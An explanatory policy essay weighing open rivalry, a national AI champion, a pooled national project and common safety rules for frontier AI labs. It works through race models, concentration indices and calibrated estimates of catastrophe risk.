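# One National AI Champion or Several Competing Firms in a Race Between States

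## The choice between one firm, several firms and a joint project

When a country has several leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies and a foreign rival close behind, its government has to decide whether to let the companies compete, back one of them against the rest, or merge their work into a single national effort. It can also keep them separate and limit how fast they all develop AI. The United States is in this position in late 2026. Three of its companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) lead, and Chinese developers are some months behind.

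Frontier labs are companies or public bodies that develop the most capable AI models of their time. They divide their money, staff and computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, for example by testing for dangerous abilities or checking that a model does what its developers intended. The number of labs in a country and who controls them affect this division, as well as how fast the country advances in AI, how easily a foreign intelligence service can steal a model, and how much power ends up with whoever runs the best lab.

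### Four options

Open rivalry is the simplest option, since the state only has to leave things as they are. American policy is close to this. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president. Each company agreed to have internal safety controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that the accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and leaves each lab free to develop as fast as it likes.

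A national champion is a firm that the state favours over its domestic competitors so that it can win abroad. The favour might be a subsidy, a large government contract, first claim on scarce chips and electricity, or permission to buy a competitor. The other firms may survive, but with less to spend.

A pooled national project combines the staff, computing power and models of a country's labs, usually under state control. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is a research note on such plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.

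A common rule is a limit on speed or a safety requirement that binds every domestic lab while the labs remain separate firms. In Gan's version, the rule sets the share of its computing power that each lab may use to make models more capable. Other examples would be a cap on the size of training runs or a compulsory test before each new model.

| Option | Independent labs | Owner | Who sets the speed |
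|---|---|---|---|
| Open rivalry | Several | Private investors | Each lab for itself |
| National champion | One strong lab, perhaps with weaker ones beside it | Private investors, sometimes with a state stake | Mostly the champion, under pressure from the state |
| Pooled national project | One | Usually the state | The state |
| Common rule | Several | Private investors | The regulator, for all labs at once |

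Open rivalry and a common rule differ only in the last column. The common rule is therefore the comparison to keep in mind for any proposal of consolidation, which means reducing the number of independent domestic labs by merger, state direction or nationalisation. If the complaint is that competing labs go too fast, a government can slow them down without changing how many there are or who owns them. A merger needs some further reason, such as secrecy or the gain from putting all the chips in one place.

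The options can also be combined. A government could favour a champion and still bind it to a safety requirement, or run a national project with competing teams inside it.

### A race on two levels

Frontier labs compete with each other inside a country while the countries also compete with each other. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes role-playing games about the future of AI in which races emerged between companies alone, between companies with state backing, and directly between states. Races between companies alone emerged especially when states gave the companies broad autonomy and ignored the risks.

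At either level, the racers face a trade-off between speed and safety, partly because chips are limited and partly because testing takes time. Gan explains that a lab can use its computing power to serve customers, train stronger models or do safety research, and that a chip used for one is unavailable for the others. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second International AI Safety Report that a lab that holds back a model for further tests may lose customers to a less careful competitor.

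A lab may accept a risk of catastrophe that could ruin its own owners along with everyone else, because it stands to gain from winning the race and bears only part of the danger. Suppose three labs are close to a breakthrough, and the first to reach it will take most of the market. In models of such races, this gain is the prize. A lab that skips a month of tests improves its chance of winning the prize but doesn't make the prize any bigger, so its gain comes at the expense of the other two. Economists call this business stealing. Skipping the tests also makes an accident more likely, and much of that danger falls on people outside the lab, who have no say in the decision. This is the hazard externality. Each lab therefore has a reason to skip the tests, but if all three do, they finish in the same order as before, after a month less testing.

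Much the same reasoning applies to countries. Bengio and colleagues write that a state may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow its labs, particularly if it thinks other states are not adopting comparable ones. But a government can impose a rule on all three labs in its country, whereas two rival states have no authority above them and can only make an agreement and check that the other side keeps it.

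A government can end the race between its own labs and still be racing a rival abroad. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) argues that even if a common rule coordinates all the domestic labs, their government still fears falling behind a rival that has accepted no limit. A joint project likewise has no domestic competitor, but the people who run it may feel just as hurried, and the foreign rival may well be the reason the project exists.

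The distance between competitors may matter as much as their number. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put pairs of participants into a race in which each chose between safe and unsafe development. The rules of the race stayed fixed, while the experimenters varied how much a participant stood to lose by taking risks. The main finding was that people took the unsafe option when they were behind. These were individuals in a stylised game, and a company board or a ministry may behave differently. Still, the result gives some reason to worry about the lab or country in second place, a risk that can't be seen by counting competitors.

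### Effects that pull in different directions

Labs may spend less on safety, or test less, in order to advance faster. The most familiar argument for having fewer labs is that less domestic competition should reduce this corner-cutting. In Gan's model, each extra lab makes every lab race harder. The Forethought note gives some reasons to expect a smaller benefit from a merger. Teams inside one project can race each other, and regulation could reduce racing between separate firms. Competition can also give labs an incentive to look for faults in each other's systems, to publish safety research to look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

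The effect on speed is harder to predict. Putting all of a country's chips behind one programme should make it faster, while bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas should make it slower. The race between states turns on the lead, the time by which one country's best lab is ahead of the other's, and this also depends on how the rival responds. According to Forethought, a country that is well ahead has room to slow down later, when the systems become most dangerous, so going faster now could allow more caution at the end. This works only if the rival doesn't respond by pooling its own labs, and if a government that merged its labs in the name of winning is then willing to wait, which may be politically hard.

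A single project could be easier to secure because it has fewer systems to guard and could draw on the state's own protection against spies. But it would also be a much more tempting target, and attacks on it might come earlier and be more serious.

The main argument against a single project is that it would concentrate power. With several labs, outsiders to any one lab understand the technology well enough to notice abuse and have a commercial reason to expose it. Competition for customers also spreads access to advanced AI more widely. A single project would remove these checks and tie the technology closely to the government of the day. In a December 2024 note, Forethought's best guess was that centralisation would do more harm than good, mostly for this reason, but it presented the note as rough and very uncertain.

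Much of the disagreement over the four options comes from which danger people put first. Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI will want less corner-cutting, and a common rule may be enough for that. Someone who mainly fears a Chinese victory will focus on speed and theft, and will dislike a common rule on speed unless China slows down too. Someone who mainly fears a coup or a permanent dictatorship will see several independent labs as a protection, even if the labs are somewhat reckless.

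### How concentrated AI development is now

How much a merger would change depends on how many labs there are to begin with. Competition authorities measure this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). To compute it, one takes each firm's market share as a fraction, squares it, adds up the squares and multiplies by 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring the shares gives large firms more weight. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

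If three firms hold 50, 30 and 20 percent of a market, the squares of their shares sum to 0.38, or 3,800 on the index's 10,000-point scale. That is as concentrated as a market with about 2.6 equal firms. If the two smaller firms merge, two firms hold 50 percent each and the index rises to 5,000. American agencies treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, which includes every three-firm market, since the lowest possible score for three firms is 3,333, when their shares are equal. One example is the market for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory chips that sit beside AI processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply all of it, the largest of them about 57 percent, and Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts its index at 4,174.

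For the developers of frontier models, Akimitsu reports a far lower figure, around 490 in 2025, which is what about 20 developers of equal size would produce. The index is much higher when the same developers are grouped by country. Of the 164 frontier models in the 2025 sample, Chinese organisations released 79 (48 percent) and American ones 68 (41 percent). These two shares alone give a country index of about 4,000. Akimitsu's headline figure is higher, at 5,539 for 2026, up from 2,977 in 2023, but the 2026 figure is provisional and covers only 23 models released up to July. On either figure, many organisations make frontier models, but nearly all of them are Chinese or American.

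The figure of 490 counts releases, so a developer with ten middling models weighs ten times as much as a developer with one excellent model. The national shares also depend on which list of models is used. Bengio and colleagues cite a count of "notable" models from 2024 in which the United States had 64.5 percent and China 24.2 percent. Caixin Global (2026), summarising Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, gives 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones. For usage on OpenRouter, a platform that routes requests to many models, Akimitsu finds an index of about 1,150 for July 2026. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, handled about 66 percent of the activity there. But OpenRouter's customers are not a representative sample of everyone who uses AI.

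In a race, the number of labs that could come first matters more than the number that release models, and it is much smaller. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building models. Test results fit this description. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), a Chinese commentary on why American models have pulled ahead again, reports the latest ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon score 62 each. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot AI, is twelfth with 47. Counting only the three leaders, and treating them as equals, gives an index of 3,333, nearly seven times the figure for all developers.

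The gap between the two countries is less certain than these scores suggest. Artificial Analysis made its tests harder in late October, and the Kimi model had ranked fourth under the older version. On an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns of a gap of up to nine months and names American export controls among the causes.

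China's AI industry is also spread across more firms. Gul lists DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and several more, and says they compete with one another as fiercely as with foreign companies. If one or two of them fail, China still has the others. Consolidation in the United States would reduce three leading labs to two or one, and a single bad merger could damage a large part of the country's frontier research. China would have to choose among a dozen or more developers, none of which has yet overtaken the American leaders.

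## Why more competing firms can mean less safety

Economists and philosophers have used small mathematical models to study whether labs are more careful when there are fewer of them. These models mostly leave out the foreign rival, which isolates the effect of domestic competition. In most of them, having fewer firms improves safety. In one, however, two firms are less safe than three, and the reason for this difference matters when judging a real merger.

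### A race in which only the winner's safety counts

The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an Oxford technical report published as a journal article in 2016. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, equally likely to be any value between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first, and only its safety level affects the outcome. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

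μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds at most one point to a team's score. If μ is 10, the teams usually differ in skill by more than one point, so the most capable team tends to win. If μ is 0.5, a careless team can easily beat a more capable one.

A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. Here e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The expected payoffs are therefore:

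Winner: s

Each loser: (1 − e) × (the winner's s)

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. The easiest case is the one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose all the teams choose the same s, and one of them considers lowering it by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es, so the expected gain is εes/μ. Against this, the team adds ε to the chance of disaster if it wins, which happens one time in n, so the expected cost is ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

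s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. The risk of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en).

Skimping on safety helps a team just as much when it has more rivals, but is less likely to harm it, because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, and it wins less often in a larger field. When μ and e both equal 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent with two teams, 67 percent with three and 80 percent with five. Adding a team to n existing ones raises the risk whenever μ is below e(n + 1). Above that level, all the teams choose complete safety, so adding another doesn't change the risk.

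The answer changes if each team knows its own capability but not the others'. A team with capability x then chooses s = x/(1 + e(n − 1)), again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take more risks than strong ones. An extra team makes every team less careful at a given capability, but it also makes the winner more likely to be a strong team, which takes fewer risks. At high μ the second effect can be larger, and the extra team then lowers the danger. Under Armstrong and colleagues' formula, going from two teams to three lowers the risk even at low μ if enmity is below one seventh, although they write that more teams certainly make things worse at low μ.

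If all capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the gap, Δ, between the best team and the second best. The leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by dropping enough of its own precautions to overtake. Adding a team shrinks the average gap, which is μ/(n + 1) for n teams, so it always raises the danger in this case.

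The table applies the three formulas to teams with an enmity of 0.5.

| What each team knows | Risk at μ = 1, two teams | Risk at μ = 1, five teams | Risk at μ = 5, two teams | Risk at μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Five teams are safer than two in only one case in the table, when knowledge is private and μ is high. At this enmity, the reversal starts at a μ of about 3.8, where the risk is already low, at about 5 percent. Today's labs also publish test scores and sell their models to anyone, so their situation is closer to the bottom row, where more teams always means more danger.

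Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge is the most useful way to change the number of teams. They also recommend lowering the enmity between teams, for example by sharing technology or agreeing on common aims, which reduces the risk without a merger.

### Firms that divide a fixed budget

In the Oxford model, a team gives up safety directly and has no budget to divide. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead assume that each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises the firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance that AGI leads to what they call doom but delays AGI's arrival.

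If the same chips were divided among six firms instead of two, the six together would use more of them for speed, so AGI would arrive sooner and be more dangerous when it did. Any firm has a reason to hurry because it would enjoy the benefits earlier, but a firm with competitors also gains by taking first place from one of them, an effect called business stealing. This gain grows with the number of competitors because together they hold more of the prize. Gan's calibrated model also supports this conclusion.

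When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they all race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In a hypothetical example, the winner gets a prize worth 100, and every firm loses 200 if there is a catastrophe. With three firms and a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, each firm has a one-in-three chance of a prize worth 90 after allowing for the risk. That gives it an expected gain of 30 and an expected loss of 20, for a net gain of 10.

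Now suppose there are six firms, which race harder and push the risk of catastrophe to 35 percent. Each firm's expected share of the prize is about 11 and its expected loss is 70, for a net loss of 59. Even a firm that was certain to win would expect to lose 5. But a firm that dropped out while the other five continued would give up its 11 and still face most of the 70, so each firm stays in. Dziuda explains in an account from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit the firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

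*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar trap using the theory of when to invest under uncertainty. It describes a "suicide region" in which rational actors deploy a dangerous technology early even though they expect to lose by doing so. A higher risk of catastrophe makes this region larger rather than smaller.

If every firm gets more resources, AGI always arrives sooner. It is also safer if there are fewer firms than the critical number, and more dangerous if there are more. One way to understand this is that extra resources bring the end of the race closer. A firm that expects to gain on average is then better off without hurrying more. It has less reason to rush and more reason not to spoil the outcome, so it spends a larger share of its budget on safety. A firm that expects to lose on average is now closer to that loss, and its best hope is to win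 the race itself, so it spends a larger share on speed.

A merger between two firms lowers the risk because it reduces the number of racers without changing their total resources. But a state that creates a national champion usually also gives it subsidies or extra chips. This extra help should make the race safer if only a few firms remain, but could make it more dangerous if many do. Limits on computing power have the opposite pattern, making the race safer when there are many firms and possibly more dangerous when there are few. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors first and then supporting those that remain. A government would find it hard to do this precisely, because the critical number of firms depends on the size of the prize and the odds of catastrophe, and nobody has measured either.

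Two other policies don't change the number of private firms. If one firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer course, the others should slow down too, because they have less to fear from a rival that isn't rushing, and all of them can end up better off. This also gives a selfish firm a reason to ask for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may support common rules because the rules relieve the pressure to keep up.

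The other policy is a cautious public entrant, a state-backed project that puts safety ahead of speed. Adding a competitor would normally raise the danger, but this one encourages the private firms to be more careful and creates some chance that a careful developer wins the race. A public project that hurried like the others would not have these benefits. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues say only that such policies improve welfare in some environments.

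### Why two firms might be worse than three

One of these three economists had earlier reached a very different conclusion about the number of competitors. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), N players each decide how few restrictions to put on a risky technology. Looser restrictions make a player's version stronger, but if any player goes past an unknown threshold, everyone suffers the catastrophe. The danger therefore depends on the loosest restrictions any player chooses, regardless of who wins.

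The least cautious player sets the risk for everyone, so a player that is more cautious than its rivals reduces its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. All the players therefore settle on the same level of caution. The player that most values winning relative to avoiding catastrophe determines how low that level is.

For the case in which risk rises in a straight line as restrictions loosen, Polborn works out the chance of a catastrophe in the best equilibrium:

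P = 1 / [1 + (N²/(N − 1)) × (1 + π/N)/(απ)]

Here π is the value of winning to the player who values it most, divided by the loss from a catastrophe, and α measures how much a small advantage in strength improves the chance of winning. Polborn sets π at 0.1. If α is 3, the chance of catastrophe is 6.7 percent with two players, 6.1 percent with three and 4.5 percent with five. If α is 30, it is 42, 39 and 32 percent. A single developer would take no risk, because it wins whatever it does.

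In this model, merging three labs into two makes the outcome slightly worse, but merging them into one makes it much better. The value of α matters far more than the number of firms, as long as there are at least two. These are the best-case outcomes, and there is always another equilibrium in which everyone drops all restrictions, because no player gains by being careful alone.

The two models differ in how adding competitors changes a firm's incentives. In the Oxford model, the gain from cutting a corner stays the same, but the expected harm to the team shrinks, because its carelessness hurts it only if it wins and more rivals make winning less likely. In Polborn's model, the expected harm hardly changes, since "dead is dead," as Polborn puts it, however many others die too. The gain shrinks instead, because a little more recklessness is less likely to decide a contest among many firms.

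The better model for AI depends on the danger. If the main fear is that the first superhuman system escapes control, the winner's precautions matter most, and the Oxford model fits better. If any lab's system could help a terrorist make a pathogen, the least careful lab matters even if it comes last, and Polborn's model fits better. I would not put much weight on its favorable result for larger fields, though, because the comparison holds the keenest player fixed while others join.

 
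In practice a newcomer may be keener to win than any of the existing labs, and the whole field would then become more reckless.

### People and language models in the same race

Experiments could in principle settle whether real decision-makers behave as these models assume. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) compared people with language models in a simplified race between two companies, then ran races between three, four and five companies using only language models. The human data came from the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

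In each round, every company chooses between safe development, which moves it forward one step, and unsafe development, which moves it one and a half. No company sees the others' choices until all have chosen. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average, and the companies don't know when it will end. The company furthest ahead at the end gets a prize of 100, split equally if there is a tie.

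A company also earns more in each round by developing unsafely, whatever its rival does. Two safe companies earn 1 each, and two unsafe ones earn 2 each. If one is safe and the other unsafe, the safe one earns 0.6 and the unsafe one 2.4. But the winner may suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this is the fraction of rounds in which it chose unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. A loser doesn't face this risk and keeps its small earnings.

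Over the first five rounds of the two-company race, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and 73 to 83 percent for three Gemini models. People differed from one another much more than repeated runs of the same model did, so even GPT-5.4-nano, whose rate was close to the human average, was not a good stand-in for them.

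Only the two small OpenAI models took part in the larger races, and their unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of companies:

| Companies in the race | Unsafe choices by GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices by GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| Four | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| Five | 21.9% | 84.0% |

These figures are very weak evidence of how the number of companies affects safety, because they rest on ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size, and there was no matching two-company race. The payoffs also changed with group size. Two companies that both play safe earn 1 each per round, whereas five that all play safe lose 0.2 each. Pham and colleagues therefore do not attribute the difference to group size alone.

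There is also some doubt about whether language models follow the game at all. In one test, another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Telling a model that its company's executive liked or disliked risk shifted its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, far more than any difference between three companies and five.

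The human data are more informative, although people faced only one opponent. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round, which multiplied the odds by about 1.8. This result and the effect of falling behind came from exploratory analysis. The experimenters' preregistered predictions failed. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices.

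If labs copy each other in this way, having more labs makes it more likely that one will start cutting corners and the rest will follow, though this is a guess from two-player data. The setback in this game hurts only the winner, so the experiment can't test the hazard externality that the formal models depend on.

### Prizes, customers and the cost of safety

In all of these models, the winner gets a large prize that the losers don't. The AI market has not worked like that so far, since several labs sell similar AI systems and the lead changes often. That may not last if one lab's AI speeds up its research so much that no other lab can catch up. A winner-take-all prize also limits the number of racers by itself. Naudé and Dimitri (2018) find in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* that when every team has to pay for its research and only one can win, only the most competitive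 teams enter.

If the size of the prize is the problem, a government could try to shrink it instead of merging firms. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a pledge to the Oxford model: whoever wins gives a share τ of its extremely large profits to good causes. If the firms regard the donations as d times as bad as a disaster, with d between 0 and 1, enmity falls from e to

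e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

When three labs know each other's capabilities, and μ and enmity (e) both equal 1, the risk of disaster is 75 percent. Merging two of the labs lowers it to 67 percent. If all three instead pledge half the prize to causes they mostly like (d = 0.2), enmity falls to 0.56 and the risk to 57 percent. The pledge lowers the risk more than the merger in this example, but it would be hard to enforce because a firm that had won such a race might be powerful enough to ignore its promise.

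The models also assume that safety work slows development, which is true of only some of it. An AI system that ignores its instructions is a worse product, so a lab has commercial reasons to fix that. But months of testing for rare and dangerous abilities delay a release and bring in no revenue. The assumption therefore fits best for the precautions that matter most for preventing a catastrophe.

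Customers could weaken the race by rewarding safety. They do reward the kinds they can see, such as reliability and privacy, but they can hardly judge a small chance of a disaster that would mostly hurt other people. Bengio and colleagues explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that firms have less reason to invest in safety when harms are widespread, delayed or hard to trace. The threat of lawsuits may not help much either. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that for many AI start-ups, falling behind competitors feels more urgent than liability for a rare catastrophe. It proposes compulsory insurance, because an insurer has money at stake and is not in the race.

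### The "race to the top"

Some people in the industry think competition can raise standards as well as lower them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called this a "race to the top". A lab that takes more precautions and stays at the frontier shows that both are possible, so its rivals have to follow or explain to their staff, customers and regulators why they haven't. Some evidence supports this. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stricter safeguards to more capable models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones within a year. But Bengio and colleagues find little evidence on how well such voluntary measures work in the long term.

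The formal models give different results on this reply. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a careful firm can slow the others down, provided they believe it will stay careful. A policy that a company can rewrite whenever it likes is a weak commitment to staying careful. In Polborn's model, one careful firm can't lower the risk alone, because the least careful firm determines it. The human experiment gives some support to the idea that one firm's care can influence others, because people were more likely to switch to safe development after their opponent had played safe.

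Amodei's position has moved towards common limits. Quartz reads his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, as saying that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down. *AIpocalypse Now* (Ferguson, 2026) quotes him as writing by September that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He called for external evaluators in every frontier lab and for common safety standards among companies in democratic countries. Both measures would be much less necessary if a lab could get its rivals to follow its example.

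## How much the number of firms matters in a calibrated model

The race models described so far mostly use abstract quantities, so a government cannot use them to estimate how much safer two labs would be than three. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the same two forces, business stealing and the hazard externality, using months, compute shares and probabilities. In the main example, the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent with three racing labs, 53 percent with two, and 6 percent with a single lab or any number of labs under a common rule. The direction of these results holds up fairly well when the assumptions change, but the percentages do not.

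### The takeoff period

Gan models the labs during a takeoff period, when AI speeds up AI research. The period starts when an AI system can automate machine learning engineering and ends when an AI system surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan's earlier paper on monthly limits to catastrophe risk, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), uses the same takeoff model.

Each lab puts a constant share x of its computing power into research that makes models more capable. It puts 5 percent into safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end, and grows at the rate

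dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

K is the lab's total computing power, which doubles every six months. φ(F) is the productivity of research at capability level F, and it rises tenfold over the period because better models do better research. Because of the square root, a lab needs four times the research compute to go twice as fast. A lab that puts half its compute into research finishes in 18 months and covers the second half of the capability range in the last three months.

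Cutting the share of compute a lab uses for research lengthens the period less than one might expect, because the lab's total compute keeps growing. A cut from 50 to 25 percent lengthens it from 18 months to 22, and a cut to 0.06 percent lengthens it to 69. By month 69 the lab would have nearly 3,000 times the compute it started with, so even 0.06 percent would be more than three times what a lab at 50 percent uses for research at the start. This assumes that compute can keep doubling every six months for almost six years, which is generous.

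The danger in the model is a loss of control over AI or some other catastrophic failure. Its rate per month, the hazard, is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The h term is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, and it accumulates every month. The k term is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it accumulates with each gain in capability. S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the 5 percent share cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to 36 percent of what it would have been.

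H is the total hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed H is 1.39, so the probability is 75 percent. Three quarters of H comes from the last three months.

### What a month of delay is worth

A lab that slows down reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends longer at that level with a dangerous model in use. The value of a month, V, is the net amount by which one more month of delay lowers H:

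V(x) = H′(x)/τ(x)

H′(x) is the hazard added by a small rise in the research share, and τ(x) is how many months that rise saves. At 50 percent research, the knowledge from one more month would lower H by about 0.108, while the longer exposure would raise it by about 0.026. The net reduction, V, is 0.083 after rounding, which Gan writes as 8.3 percent a month. If every lab took that extra month, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 73 percent.

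Another month is worth less to labs that are already slow, because they have less hazard left to remove. V is 5.0 percent when the research share is 11 percent and 0.25 percent when the share is 0.06 percent.

### When a racing lab stops speeding up

Each lab chooses its research share to make this payoff as large as possible:

e^(−average H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

The first factor is the chance that no lab causes a catastrophe, because a catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's stake. The second discounts the payoff for the time the lab has to wait. The bracket is the lab's expected value if there is no catastrophe.

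| Symbol | Meaning | Value with three racing labs |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of labs | 3 |
| T | Months until the lab finishes the takeoff period | 18 |
| r | Discount rate | 0.25% a month |
| B | What each lab is worth without the prize | Any amount |
| Π | The prize, which only one lab gets | 3B |
| p | A lab's chance of winning the prize | 1/3 |
| π | The prize as a share of what all the labs are worth together, Π/(Π + NB) | 0.5 |
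| κ | How much an early finish helps a lab to win the prize | 0.075 a month |

Each month by which a lab finishes ahead of a rival multiplies its odds against that rival by e^κ. At the value of κ in the table, a lead of one year multiplies them by 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if all three are level.

Suppose one of three equal labs speeds up enough to finish a month sooner, while the others carry on as before. It gains 0.25 percent of its expected payoff by waiting less, and another 2.5 percent because it is more likely to win the prize. Its own system accounts for only a third of the industry's danger, so it raises the average hazard by V/3. It therefore keeps speeding up until V/3 reaches 2.75 percent, which makes V 8.3 percent. For any number of labs, the stopping point is

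V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Now suppose a common rule sets one research share for all the labs, so as to maximise their combined payoff. If they all finish a month sooner, nobody's chance of winning improves and the average hazard rises by the whole of V. The rule therefore stops at

V = r

Gan calls the right-hand side of each equation a hurdle, because it is the fall in hazard that a lab or regulator demands before accepting one more month of delay. The table gives the hurdle and its two parts, in percent per month, for different numbers of labs when the prize is worth 3B.

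| Racing labs | Nr | κ(N − 1)π | Hurdle | Compute for research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.25% | 0 | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two | 0.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 1.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Five | 1.25% | 11.3% | 12.5% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

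With four or five labs, the labs put all their compute into research except the 5 percent for safety, and use none to serve customers. They would go faster still if they had more compute. A single lab faces the same hurdle as it would under a common rule, because it has no rival to take the prize from and there is no other lab to bear the danger.

Reducing three labs to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, and reducing them to one lowers it by 69. Most of the benefit comes from the last merger, because one rival is enough to make the labs race for the prize. A common rule lowers the risk by the same 69 points without any merger. Even if the rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most a year, it would lower the risk to 47 percent, which is still less than with two labs racing.

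Other changes reduce the risk about as much as removing one lab. With three labs, the risk is 49 percent if a head start helps only half as much, or if the prize shrinks from 3B to B. If every lab must put 25 percent of its compute into safety, the labs raise research to 75 percent, but the risk still falls to 54 percent. One lab slowing down alone would reduce the risk only about a quarter as much as a common rule does.

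### How much of the rush comes from the prize

Making the prize smaller, or less dependent on who finishes early, would weaken the contest for it, while liability or compulsory insurance would reduce the hazard externality. Gan estimates how much each force matters by removing it from the three-lab race.

If finishing early did not help a lab win the prize, the labs would stop at V = 3r, or 0.75 percent. They would put 0.33 percent of their compute into research, take 55 months to finish, and face a risk of 12 percent. On this calculation, the contest for the prize accounts for 63 of the 69 percentage points of difference in risk between racing and a common rule, or 91 percent.

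The contest accounts for much less of the reduction in risk if the hazard externality is removed first. Each lab then counts all of the hazard that its own research adds, but still competes for the prize. It stops at V = 2.75 percent and puts 3.1 percent of its compute into research, and the risk is 33 percent. Removing the contest as well lowers the risk by a further 27 points, which is 39 percent of the total reduction. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 percent.

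The order matters because each force makes the other stronger. The chance of taking the prize is worth 2.5 percent a month to a lab. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard will accept three times as much danger for that gain as one that counts all of it, so the contest adds 7.5 percent to the hurdle. Removing either force ends this multiplication and, in the main example, makes three labs much safer than two labs that still face both.

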